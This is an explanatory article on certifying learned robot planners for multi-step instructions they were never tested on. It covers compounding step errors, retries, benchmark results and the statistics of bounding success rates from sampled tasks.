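# Certifying learned robot planners for multi-step instructions they were never tested on

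## Learned planners, composed instructions and what a certificate claims

A learned planner is a trained model that takes an instruction in ordinary language and images from a robot's cameras, and produces a sequence of steps for the robot to carry out. Engineers are fitting such planners to robot arms and humanoids that handle objects in homes, laboratories and factories. A skill is one short behaviour, such as opening a drawer or picking up a cup. A composed instruction requires several skills in some order. People can give a robot with a few dozen skills far more composed instructions than anyone could test, because skills can follow one another in so many ways.

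Certifying a planner means making a definite statement about its behaviour, including on instructions nobody has tried, and setting out the evidence for the statement, the assumptions behind it and how much confidence it deserves. Legal approval is a separate matter, though it may draw on such statements. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) distinguishes demonstrated capability from reliability, and certificates concern reliability. A video of a robot folding a towel is good evidence that it can fold a towel, but weaker evidence that it will do so reliably in daily use, where conditions vary endlessly and drift away from those in training, and small errors build up over a long task.

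### A kitchen instruction

A user might tell a household robot, "Take the soup out of the fridge, heat it in the plastic bowl, bring it to the table, and don't leave the fridge open."

Most of the instruction is a series of ordered steps. The robot must open the fridge, find the soup, lift it out, pour it into a bowl, heat the bowl and carry it to the table. Physics fixes much of this order, but the robot may close the fridge before or after it pours the soup.

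When an instruction mentions "the plastic bowl", the robot has to work out which object the speaker means. The cupboard may hold a metal bowl next to the plastic one, or two plastic bowls.

The last clause is a standing condition, which applies throughout the task and at its end. A robot can deliver hot soup in the right bowl and still violate this condition. The condition must allow the door to open, since the soup is behind it, but the speaker doesn't say how long the door may stay open.

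### Two designs

In one design, a language model picks from a list of named skills and separate controllers execute them. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) describes how an early system of this kind, SayCan, works. SayCan gives every skill on the list two scores, one for how useful it would be towards the instruction and one for how feasible it is from the robot's present situation. It runs the skill with the highest combined score, then scores the list again, and finishes when a special "stop" entry scores highest. At the start of the soup task, "open the fridge" would score well on both counts, but "carry the bowl to the table" would not, because there is no soup in the bowl yet.

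SayCan never writes out a multi-step plan, so nobody can check one before the robot moves. Text2Motion writes out the whole sequence and tests it against the goal and the geometry of the scene before execution. This difference matters a great deal for certification, perhaps more than is apparent in a demonstration.

Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, divides the work this way. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how the model observes the room, works out the steps, hands them to a second model that moves the robot, and tracks progress until the task is done. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, the model can also call functions that a user has defined, which is the simplest form of the named-skill design. The planner also has to know when a step has finished. Innovation Post reports that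 ER 2 is 91.3% accurate at finding the moment when an action is complete or should stop, with an average error of 0.96 seconds, but only 57.4% accurate at sorting a task's progress into five bands from start to finish.

The other design is the vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot motions directly. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* traces it to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google started with a language model that also accepts images and trained it to generate robot actions. The basic design does not require the model to name a step before moving. Given the soup instruction, such a model would begin to move the arm, and an observer would have to infer from the movement which step it was on.

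Google DeepMind introduced its newest VLA model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026 (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Physical Intelligence, which makes the π0 and π0.5 models, has since October let selected customers fine-tune its latest models on their own data and run them over the internet. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) presents the company's ability to update the underlying models rapidly as an advantage. These updates are a complication for anyone holding a certificate, because the tests behind it are evidence about the model as it was before the update.

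Developers often combine the two designs. When Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted car parts into trays at two Mercedes-Benz plants, a reasoning model followed the workflow and an action model controlled the arms and hands, as Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports. A certifier can then inspect named steps, but a neural network produces each one.

Giving a robot its instructions one step at a time seems to make it somewhat more dependable, but most attempts still fail. *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in simulation. The models had learned 50 single skills, and the test used 19 two-step combinations absent from their training, with 20 attempts at each. Motus, the best of the four, completed both steps in order in 10.0% of attempts when it received the whole instruction at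 once, 17.4% when it received one skill at a time in the correct order, and 19.7% when it was also told when to switch. For π0.5 the three figures were 0.3%, 0.8% and 1.6%. The comparison favors the step-by-step design, since a planner in a real kitchen would have to work out the order for itself.

### What "unseen" means

Developers often say that a robot has performed a task it never saw in training. The phrase covers three situations, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the others.

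The wording of an instruction may be new, as when a robot that learned "heat the soup" hears "warm up the broth". Current models handle this fairly well. *APT* (2026) tested π0.5 on a pick-and-place task and on a task that involved putting items from a table into a box and closing it. The model succeeded more than 80% of the time on each. When instructions were given one at a time, replacing their verbs and nouns with others barely changed performance.

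A robot may face a scene it was not trained on. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure published results for its Helix 2.5 system in 30 homes that it had kept out of training. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* lists the three jobs: tidying a living room, folding towels and putting them away, and making beds. The robots completed 56% of trials, against 9% for a comparable model without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour. Figure counted only whole tasks as successes, a demanding standard, as Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes. The results are the company's own and have not been independently reviewed. The robots had also trained on the same three jobs elsewhere, so the results are evidence of how they handle unfamiliar rooms, but offer little evidence of how they handle unfamiliar instructions.

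The combination may also be new even though every part of it is familiar. Suppose a robot has learned to take milk from a fridge and, separately, to heat soup from the counter. The soup instruction then requires only familiar steps, but in an order that no training example contained. *AC-VLA* (2026) uses the term "compositional generalization" for the ability to carry out new instructions by recombining familiar sub-skills. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) uses it more broadly, to cover new combinations of objects, destinations and backgrounds. New combinations of skills are the hard case for certification, because a planner that will meet mostly new combinations cannot be certified by listing the ones it has passed.

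The experiments suggest that this kind of novelty is difficult in its own right. In the *APT* tests, the same π0.5 that handled changed wording failed when a single prompt contained several tasks. Zhang and colleagues took a model trained on single skills and trained it further on a limited set of combinations. It then succeeded on 40.0% of attempts at those combinations, 15.0% at combinations that partly overlapped with them and 4.4% at combinations with no overlap. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, point to one cause, which they call a vision shortcut. During training, the camera image is often enough to predict the task, so the model can learn to rely on the image and neglect the words. If a robot always fetched milk from a particular fridge during training, it may fetch milk when it sees that fridge, even when the instruction is to fetch something else.

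These limits can be reduced. The training method in *APT* produced a model that could chain tasks from one prompt, and Yang and colleagues report gains on undemonstrated combinations with three VLA models. But the limits do mean that a high score on single skills, or in new homes, cannot replace evidence about new combinations.

### Four kinds of claim

Someone who certifies a planner for the kitchen could be claiming any of four quite different things.

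The most familiar claim is an average success rate, such as that the robot succeeds at least 90% of the time over the instructions households actually give. This average depends on the task distribution, which is the probability of each combination of instruction, scene and goal. It can also hide large differences between tasks. 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives Google DeepMind's test results for Gemini Robotics 2.5 as 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The plain average of the three is about 73%, but a customer who buys the robot to sweep will get a success rate much nearer to 52%.

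A stronger claim covers every task in a class, for instance that the robot succeeds at least 90% of the time on each instruction that can be built from a given set of skills. This implies an average success rate of at least 90% on any mix of those instructions, but a high average does not imply the claim about every task. If a household gives a hundred instructions equally often, and the robot always succeeds on ninety-nine and always fails on the other, its average is 99% and the claim about every task is false. Testing can refute such a claim with one bad task, but establishing it requires an argument that also covers untested tasks.

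The certifier may instead claim that the plan is correct on paper: if each step does what its name promises, the soup ends up hot, in the plastic bowl and on the table, with the fridge shut. Lin and colleagues show how far this is from success by splitting the probability that a plan works into two factors:

P(plan fits the instruction and every step succeeds) = P(plan fits the instruction) × P(every step succeeds, given the plan)

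In one example from Lin and colleagues, a robot has to pick up a hook, pull a distant blue object closer with it, pick up the object and place it on a rack. This sequence is correct, but it fails if the robot grasps the hook at a point from which it cannot pull the object far enough. A robot can also carry out its plan without error and still miss the goal, for example by moving only one of two dishes when told to move all the dishes from the table to the sink. Lin and colleagues' planner checks both the goal and the geometry in advance. On their table-top problems it succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 13% for earlier language-based planners.

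Finally, a certificate may guarantee only the absence of specified harms, such as that the robot never presses against a person with more than a set force, or that the fridge door never stays open for more than two minutes. This claim is no substitute for the others, because a robot that stands still all day satisfies both guarantees. A robot that brings the soup every time may still violate either one. A claim about harm can also depend on parts of the robot outside the planner. For its smaller VLA model, Google DeepMind (2026) recommends adding a reasoning model to judge the meaning of actions, low-level controllers to avoid collisions and limit force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware.

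### Success probability and confidence

Certificates based on tests usually contain two percentages, which are easy to confuse. In "With 95% confidence, the robot succeeds at least 90% of the time", the 90% is a lower bound on the robot's success rate over some range of tasks. The 95% describes how reliable the testing procedure is, meaning that if testers repeated it many times and computed a new lower bound each time, at least 95% of those bounds would be at or below the true success rate.

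Infobae reports a 96% success rate from the Mercedes-Benz plants, which could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000. At 95% confidence, the standard exact calculation gives a lower bound of about 82% for the short test and just under 95% for the long one. More testing at the same success rate raises the bound without making the robot any better. Raising the confidence level to 99% with the same 25 attempts reduces the bound to about 76%.

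Interpreting failures requires the same care. Motus failed all 20 attempts at some of the combinations in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but a model with a true success rate of 14% would still fail all 20 about 5% of the time. All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent and resemble the intended use, so a thousand trials with trays of car parts would be weak evidence about how well a robot handles soup.

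### Five approaches

Researchers try to support claims like these in five main ways. Some run the robot on a sample of tasks and compute a lower bound on its average success rate. Others search for combinations where the planner fails, because a single confirmed failure is stronger evidence about a sweeping claim than many successes. A third group translates the instruction into a formal task and proves that the plan satisfies it, given a description of what each skill does. A fourth uses past cases with known answers to calibrate when the planner is unsure enough that it should ask a person or stop. The last group aims only to guarantee that quantities such as speed and force stay within limits whatever the planner orders, and does not certify success.

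## Why a sequence of steps is harder to assure than one action

All five approaches have to cope with the number of possible instructions growing much faster than the number of skills. A robot with 50 skills has 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs of different skills and, if skills may repeat, 50⁵ = 312.5 million five-step sequences. At one minute an attempt, testing each pair 20 times would take 34 days of continuous running. Testing each five-step sequence once, at five minutes an attempt, would take nearly 3,000 years. Adding a fifty-first skill would add one single action to the test plan and another 32.5 million five-step sequences.

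Many of these sequences make no sense. The 34 tasks in *CALVIN*, a simulated benchmark (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021), could form about 45 million sequences of five. The benchmark kept only 1,000, after repetitive sequences were removed along with impossible ones, such as closing a drawer and then placing a block in it. But even if only one in a thousand of the 312.5 million sequences made sense, 312,500 would remain, and each could come up in many kitchens.

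There are too many possible tasks to prove a claim about all of them by trying each one. We can still estimate the average success rate from a random sample, because the precision of the estimate depends mainly on the size of the sample.

### How errors accumulate

Write S₁ for the event that the first step succeeds, S₂ for the second, and so on. The chain rule of probability gives the chance that all n steps succeed:

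P(all n succeed) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ given S₁) × … × P(Sₙ given that all earlier steps succeeded)

The probability that every step succeeds is the product of each step's probability of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. This holds exactly, however the steps affect one another. If each step succeeds 95% of the time regardless of what happened before, a ten-step sequence succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Raising that to 90% requires a success rate of about 98.95% per step, so the developer would have to cut failures from one in 20 to about one in 95.

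Steps are rarely independent, though. Suppose a certifier knows only that each of the ten steps succeeds in 95% of runs. In the worst case the failures never coincide, so each step spoils a different 5% of the runs and only half of the runs survive:

P(all ten succeed) ≥ 1 − (10 × 0.05) = 50%

If each of ten steps succeeds in 95% of runs, the robot completes the whole task in somewhere between 50% and 95% of runs. The rate is 95% if all ten steps fail in the same runs, and 50% if no two steps fail in the same run. If we don't know how the failures overlap, we can guarantee only 50%. To guarantee 90% for ten steps, each step would need to succeed in 99% of runs, and for twenty steps at 95% the guarantee falls to zero.

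Even the 50% holds only if the ten rates come from runs of the whole sequence. Developers usually measure each skill by itself, from a tidy start. Those rates guarantee nothing about a sequence, because one skill may leave the robot in a position from which the next always fails. The useful rates are the conditional ones in the chain rule, which give each step's chance of success when all earlier steps have succeeded. If a certifier can show that each of these is at least 95%, the ten-step sequence is guaranteed a success rate of at least about 60%, without assuming the steps are independent.

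### Five tasks in a row

The CALVIN benchmark can be used to check this arithmetic. A simulated robot arm stands at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, two lights and three blocks. It receives a chain of five instructions, one at a time, and gets the next only when the simulator confirms that it has completed the current one. The standard limit is 360 control steps per task (*MAST-VLA*, 2026). Running out of time ends the chain, and the arm returns to a neutral position only between chains. The published success rates are cumulative (*What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?*, 2026), so the second figure is the share of chains in which the robot completed at least two tasks. Dividing each later figure by the one before it gives the conditional rate, which is the robot's success rate on a task once it has completed the earlier ones.

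In *XR-1*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained and tested a VLA model of the same name in the same simulated environment. The model completed the first task in 96.4% of chains, and at least two, three, four and five tasks in 90.8%, 84.5%, 79.8% and 74.1%. If it had completed every task as reliably as the first, it would have completed all five in 83% of chains. When it had completed the preceding tasks, its success rate on each of the second to fifth tasks was between 92.9% and 94.4%, lower than on the first. The same calculation from the first-task rate gives 68% for π0.5, which completed all five tasks in 64.4% of chains.

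The gap is wider for some stronger systems. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports 100% success on the first task but 88.1% on all five, in an environment the model had not seen in training. Chance in the first-task result can't explain this drop. With 1,000 successes in 1,000 attempts, the true rate is at least 99.7% at 95% confidence, and even 99.7% on each task would give more than 98% for the chain. A system in *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) completed at least one task in 995 of 1,000 chains and all five in 779.

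| System | Reported by | First task | All five, if each task matched the first | All five, measured | Fifth task, given the first four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALVIN's original baseline | Mees and colleagues | 48.9% | 2.8% | 0.08% | 16% |
| π0.5 | Fan and colleagues | 92.5% | 68% | 64.4% | 91% |
| XR-1 | Fan and colleagues | 96.4% | 83% | 74.1% | 93% |
| EmbodiedSkills | *EmbodiedSkills* | 99.5% | 98% | 77.9% | 90% |
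| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* | 100% | 100% | 88.1% | 95% |

The rows come from different training conditions, so they can't be used to rank the systems. In every row, though, the first-task success rate overestimated success on the whole chain. This may be partly because of the handoff state, the physical situation that one skill leaves for the next. Zhang and colleagues therefore list each skill's success rate in isolation beside their results for combinations. The later tasks may also be harder. A robot must pick up a block before placing it, so placing tasks will tend to come late in a chain.

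Assuming that steps succeed independently can also underestimate how often a whole sequence succeeds. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) completed the first task in 88.9% of chains, which predicts that it would complete all five in 55.5%, but the actual figure was 57.1%. This can happen when some scenes are easier than others. Suppose the success rate per step is 98% in half of all kitchens and 82% in the other half. The average per step is 90%, which predicts 59% over five steps, but the true average is 64% because the chains that survive the first steps are mostly in the easy kitchens. The five-step success rate in a hard kitchen would be 37%.

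Small improvements per step also accumulate. In *EquiVLA* (2026), a change to the model's design raised success on all five tasks from 48.5% to 64.3%, which corresponds to an increase from about 86.5% to 91.5% per task. Someone who tested only single tasks would see a five-point gain and might underestimate its effect on the full sequence.

### One instruction for the whole task

CALVIN is a lenient test of composed instructions, because the robot receives one step at a time. *LADDER* (2026) tests robots that are given all the steps at once. The benchmark has 145 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves between one and ten objects, or moves the same object several times. Given the full instruction, VLA models succeeded on 85.4% of attempts at one-step tasks, 26.9% at two steps and 0.0% at five. If each step had succeeded independently at the one-step rate, they would have succeeded on 73%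 at two steps and 45% at five. On a real arm, the success rate fell from 66.7% on single steps to 1.2% on longer tasks.

The product formula is useless here. The arm could physically do each step, but the model could not reliably turn a long sentence into a sequence of movements. When a separate vision-language model split the instruction into steps, checked each result and ordered retries, success was 58.4% at two steps and 8.3% at five. These rates are much better than the model achieved alone, but still below what the product formula gives for a one-step rate of 80.2%.

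Physical execution remains a serious limit. In a diagnostic version of the test, the simulator supplied the correct steps and signaled exactly when each was done, but the same VLA models still succeeded on only 29.6% of all tasks. The best system in *LADDER* used GPT-6 Astra to call simple movement commands in place of a VLA model. It reached 62.0%, but it had perfect depth readings from the simulator and took considerable time and money to run.

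*MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) tests planning separately. Its planners read text reports and call named skills, which a simulator executes, so a planner can't fail by misreading an image. The tasks need between 10 and 90 skill executions and involve one to three robots. After training on examples of similar tasks, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, succeeded on 72.7% of tasks with 10 to 15 skills, 39.3% with 16 to 30, 32.4% with 31 to 45, 30.0% with 46 to 65 and 21.9% with 66 to 90.

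A constant error rate per skill fits these figures badly. The result for the shortest tasks implies a success rate of about 97.5% per skill. At that rate, the model would score 56% in the second band, well above the measured figure, and 14% in the last, well below it. The longest band also has a larger share of multi-robot tasks than the shortest, and on undisturbed tasks the trained model scored 67.6% with one robot and 11.4% with more than one. Some of the decline with length may therefore be due to coordination between robots.

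Bernat and colleagues compared short and long tasks within the same scenarios. All four models they tested completed a smaller share of goals on the long tasks, with drops of 1.5 to 30.1 percentage points. However, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did not get steadily worse as tasks grew longer, so a certifier can't test short tasks and extrapolate to long ones.

### Problems that single actions do not have

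A robot can often judge a single action from its current camera images. Longer instructions may depend on events that have left no visible trace. *LADDER* includes tasks such as putting a spoon on a cloth, then in a pot, then back on the cloth. The spoon on the cloth looks the same after the first move as after the last, so a model that sees only the current image can't tell whether it has finished. Systems built on VLA models averaged 2.3% on these tasks, though most of the tasks were also long.

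A step can also depend on instructions given much earlier. In Bernat and colleagues' tests, a user may say that one kind of object belongs in a certain container, and much later make a request that makes sense only given that rule. On undisturbed tasks, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b succeeded 5.7% of the time with the full record of the conversation, 3.0% with the last 32 messages and 1.0% with the last eight. These rates are all low, but the trend is consistent with the planner needing old information. The model did better when an accurate list of finished and unfinished goals replaced the record, and worse when a second copy of the model wrote the summary. Interruptions are hard for the same reason. In tasks with several robots, GPT-6.1 Sol successfully resumed suspended work in 12 of 21 cases, and the trained Qwen model in none of 12.

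Steps that are harmless individually can also do harm together. A robot may cut raw chicken on a board and later slice lettuce on the same board. Either action is safe alone, and both are safe in the opposite order. A checker that approves one action at a time would pass both, unless it keeps a record that the board has touched raw meat. Designers can add such a record, but only if they foresee the need for it. Both *LADDER* and Bernat and colleagues score whether the robot completes its task and do not measure this kind of harm, so their results don't show how common it is.

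An observer usually notices at once when a single action fails, but a failure in a sequence may come to light much later. If the robot takes gravy from the fridge when the user wanted soup, it can carry out every later step perfectly and the mistake may still go unnoticed until dinner. In *LADDER*, systems that did not check their work left between 32.6% and 43.4% of all steps unfinished because they moved on too early and never went back. Visual checking cut this to 3.4%, but the checkers made many errors in a separate test on still images. GPT-6 Astra recognized 86.4% of unfinished steps and passed the rest as complete. Gemini Robotics ER 2 recognized 97.8% of unfinished steps but only 54.0% of finished ones. A robot can also undo its own work, for instance by knocking a carrot off a plate while reaching for a spoon.

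Finally, a composed instruction often has several correct plans, even when its wording is clear. Two unrelated errands of five steps each can be interleaved in 252 ways without changing the order within either errand. A test that compares the robot's plan with one model answer would mark most of these wrong. Bernat and colleagues avoid this by checking the state of the simulated world, and they check the order of actions only where it matters. Checking only the final state would be too lenient for a standing condition such as keeping the fridge shut, since a robot could leave it open for an hour and shut it just before the test ends. Having several correct plans also makes more work for the certifier, who has to cover every plan the robot might choose and the situations each one creates along the way.

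### When retries help

So far each failed step has ended the task. A person who drops a spoon picks it up again, and a robot that can do the same may do much better on long tasks than its single-attempt success rates suggest. If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, and the robot may try up to r times, the step succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ʳ

If each attempt at a step independently has an 80% chance of success, a ten-step sequence with one attempt per step succeeds only 11% of the time. Allowing a second attempt at each step raises this to 66%, and a third raises it to 92%.

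The formula assumes that the robot notices every failure, that the failure can be corrected, and that the next attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the robot notices only 86.4% of its failures, as GPT-6 Astra did in the image test, the figure for two attempts falls from 66% to 53%. A false alarm can also do damage by prompting an unnecessary retry. In *LADDER*, the instructions for one planner include a warning that repeating a finished placement can knock the object over. Some failures, such as spilling soup, can't be fixed by retrying.

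The assumption about later attempts is probably the weakest. A robot that misses a cup because it misjudges the distance will tend to misjudge it again. In *LADDER*, splitting the instruction into steps raised overall success from 11.0% to 21.7%, and adding checks and retries raised it only to 25.0%. Systems often spent the remaining time on one step they could not do and never reached the rest. Halfway through the time limit, the version with retries had completed 42.1% of all steps, and by the end it had completed 49.5%, so more time would not have helped much.

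Continuing after an error is also much easier than recovering from it. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tracked agents through CALVIN's task chains and found 65 episodes with an execution error. The agents resumed in 62 of them but completed another task in only three.

Conditions were easier in Bernat and colleagues' tests, where a failed grasp leaves the object where it was and the planner gets a report of the outcome. The trained Qwen model kept a substantial fraction of its successes when skills failed at random, although its training had included no examples of recovery. The retry formula is most believable under these conditions, which will only sometimes hold in real kitchens. CALVIN's scores already include some retries, since a robot that misses a drawer handle can reach for it again within the time limit. A certifier who multiplies those scores and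 then adds an allowance for retries would count the same attempts twice.

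## Testing a sample of tasks and bounding the success rate

The most direct way to certify a planner requires no theory of how it works. Testers draw tasks at random from those the robot will face, run the robot on them, count the successes and compute a lower bound on its average success rate. The same calculation works for a language model that picks named skills and for a VLA model that doesn't name its steps. Every kind of failure counts, whether the robot misread the instruction, chose a bad plan or dropped the bowl.

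For a household robot, testers might collect a month of instructions from several hundred homes, draw 300 of them at random, recreate each kitchen and run each instruction once. They need a clear rule for what counts as success, and the runs must not influence one another.

### When every run succeeds

Suppose the robot's true success rate is p. The chance that it succeeds n times in a row is pⁿ. If p were 99%, a streak of 299 successes would occur only 4.95% of the time, and at any lower p it would be rarer still. A tester who sees 299 successes in 299 runs can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at least 99%. To support any other rate p at the same confidence, the tester needs

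n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

For 99.9% this gives 2,995 runs. Since ln(0.05) is very close to −3, the upper bound on the failure rate after n flawless runs is about 3/n. Cutting the permitted failure rate tenfold therefore takes ten times as many runs.

Good robots often fail this test. A robot with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. Even a robot with a 99.9% success rate, which fails a tenth as often as permitted, would fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests. Testers can plan for this by deciding beforehand to tolerate one or two failures, but the test then requires more runs.

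| Claim at 95% confidence | Runs if no failure is allowed | Runs if one is allowed | Runs if two are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

### When some runs fail

Most robots today fail far more often than this, and for them the standard tool is the Clopper-Pearson interval. Suppose a robot succeeds in 63 of 70 runs, or 90%. The lower limit L is the true rate at which 63 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit U is the rate at which 63 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

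Σ (i = 63 to 70) C(70, i) Lⁱ (1 − L)⁷⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.025

Σ (i = 0 to 63) C(70, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)⁷⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.025

Here C(70, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 70 runs succeed. Solving the equations numerically gives an interval from 80.5% to 95.9%. A certifier usually cares only about the lower limit and can assign the whole 5% chance of error to that side, which raises that limit to 82.0%. So an observed success rate of 90% supports a claim of at least 82%. If all the runs succeed, the one-sided calculation reduces to the formula for a flawless streak.

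A few runs of a task give only a rough estimate of its success rate. With ten runs, the 95% interval extends about 30 percentage points either side of a success rate near 50%, and 19 points near 90%, according to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for general-purpose robots. A hundred runs reduce these margins to about 10 and 6 points. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy* (2024) revives a rarely used bound that is a little tighter than Clopper-Pearson, especially when runs are few.

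### Why tasks are the sample

These formulas assume that each run is a new draw from the task distribution. Setting up a new task takes time, so testers tend to set up a few and run each repeatedly. Repeating one task reveals little about the others, and the same applies to objects. As *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out, support for a claim about objects the robot has never seen depends on the number of objects tested, however many times the robot handled each one.

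A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much repetition is worth. If testers run n tasks m times each, the results carry about as much information as this number of independent runs:

effective sample size = n × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The quantity ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if every task is equally hard, and 1 if the robot always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest. Running 20 tasks ten times each gives 200 runs. These provide as much information as 200 independent runs if ρ is 0, about 105 if it is 0.1, 36 if it is 0.5 and only 20 if it is 1. Repeating the same tasks soon stops helping, because the equivalent number of independent runs can never exceed the number of tasks divided by ρ. With 20 tasks and ρ at 0.5, that limit is 40, however many times each task is run. For a fixed number of runs, the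 best plan is to use a different task for each run.

Runs can also depend on one another when nobody resets the robot's workspace between jobs. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated industrial benchmark, starts each job from the state the earlier jobs left. It therefore recommends counting a whole sequence of jobs as one observation or accounting for the dependence explicitly. The same problem arises when a household robot carries out a morning's instructions in one kitchen.

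Whether it is a mistake to pool runs from different tasks depends on the claim. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) pools runs from all the tasks in a benchmark and states that its intervals reflect the number of runs, not variation across tasks. Pooling is fine for a claim about the average success rate on those tasks. If anything, the usual interval is then slightly too wide, because fixing the number of runs per task removes one source of random variation. The same interval is too narrow for a claim about untested tasks from the same source.

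An alternative is to resample whole tasks, as *ChunkTrust* (2026) does. It compares two ways of running π0.5 on 50 simulated tasks, with 2,000 runs of each, and finds a gain of 6.8 percentage points in success rate. Resampling the tasks thousands of times and recalculating the gain each time gives an interval of 3.75 to 9.95 points. Treating all the runs as independent would give almost the same interval, because much of the difference between easy and hard tasks cancels out when both versions face the same ones. This cancellation doesn't occur when certifying a single planner.

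### 87,588 instructions from a sample of 20

Testing a sample can support an estimate of the success rate over a large set of instructions, but people can easily overread the result. In *Interactive Language*, Lynch, Wahid and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm at Google to push plastic blocks around a table in response to commands such as "push the blue triangle to the top left corner". From a sample, they estimated a 93.5% success rate over 87,588 different instructions, with a 95% interval from 90.08% to 96.92%.

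The robot did not attempt 87,588 instructions. The team drew 20 at random and ran each ten times. Nothing is wrong with this in principle, as a random sample of 20 represents 87,588 instructions about as well as it would represent 87 million. But the interval looks too narrow. Its half-width of 3.42 points is exactly what the usual approximation gives for 200 independent runs:

1.96 × √(0.935 × 0.065 / 200) = 0.0342

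That is correct only if all the instructions are equally hard. If each instruction always succeeds or always fails, repeat runs add no information, so the sample size is 20 and the same formula gives a margin of 10.8 points. The true margin is probably closer to the narrow figure. Lynch and colleagues give the rates for six of the instructions, which range from 80% to 100%, and chance alone would produce about that much spread with ten runs each. But six examples can't rule out a few very hard instructions. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes nothing about how the rates vary, gives a lower bound of only 66% for 20 instructions averaging 93.5%.

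Even if the robot had succeeded every time on all 20 instructions, the test could not have ruled out about 12,000 bad instructions in the full set. That would be 14% of the set, and a random sample of 20 would miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.049). Ten successes in a row on an instruction also don't prove that it is good, since they only support a success rate of at least 74%.

The result is mostly evidence about single, familiar steps, because the 87,588 instructions came from the robot's training data and fewer than 1% of the instructions in the team's test-time comparison combined several commands. Lynch and colleagues tested longer goals separately, such as arranging the blocks into a smiley face. They drew 20 goals and tried each three times. The robot reached 85% of the goals when a person watched and gave new commands as it worked, but 25% when the person had to fix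 the list of commands in advance. The 25% figure is more relevant to composed instructions, although a human still wrote the list of steps. The intervals for these longer goals are as wide as the formula gives for 20 goals, not 60 runs, so the team in effect counted tasks rather than runs.

### Toyota's study of large behaviour models

Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at Toyota Research Institute ran the most careful large test of this kind, reported in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). They trained networks on about 1,700 hours of robot data to turn camera images, the robot's own position and a text prompt into arm movements. They wanted to know whether a model that first learns many tasks, and then trains further on one, does better than a model that learns only that one.

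The evaluation used over 1,800 runs on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. Each real task had 50 runs for each model and condition, and each simulated task about 200. The people running the robots did not know which model they were testing. They set up a scene, ran every model on it in random order, and restored the scene between runs by matching the live camera view to a reference picture. A different group then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of them. If scoring errors were that common, they would outnumber the real failures of a planner that succeeds 99% of the time, which would make that success rate hard to certify.

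On average, the model first trained on many tasks beat the single-task model, both on tasks from its original training and on new ones. The advantage was clearest when testers changed the conditions. Of 16 familiar simulated tasks, it was significantly better on three in normal conditions and on ten in altered ones. On one real task, setting a breakfast table, it beat the single-task model with only 15% of the demonstrations.

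The model with broad training did badly on one familiar task, turning a cup upside down in simulation. It succeeded in only 33.5% of runs, well below the single-task model, and in 89 of 200 runs the arm never left its starting position. This fault disappeared when the team altered the conditions. Reporting only averages would have hidden it, and in a handful of runs it might have looked like bad luck.

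Even so, the study compares models and does not certify them. Barreiros and colleagues aimed for tasks on which the models would succeed about half the time, because differences between models are easiest to detect at that rate. They warn that the absolute success rates depend heavily on how hard the testers make a task. The "unseen" tasks were left out of only the first stage of training, and the model was then trained on each one before the test. The team chose the 29 tasks, so they are not a random sample of what households want. The intervals describe particular trained models, so training the same design again could give a different result.

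Barreiros and colleagues calculate that after 50 runs, the interval for the success rate is usually 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and they suggest that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

### Stopping early

Telling two planners apart takes many runs if their success rates are close. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from 70% takes about 356 independent runs of each planner, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the difference. Stopping a test once the results look convincing breaks the usual guarantee, and so does extending it after a failure. Suppose a tester plans 299 flawless runs, sees one failure, and continues to 473 runs, the number in the table that allows one failure. Either plan alone would wrongly pass a robot with a 99% success rate at most 5% of the time, but combining them this way raises the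 rate to 7.6%.

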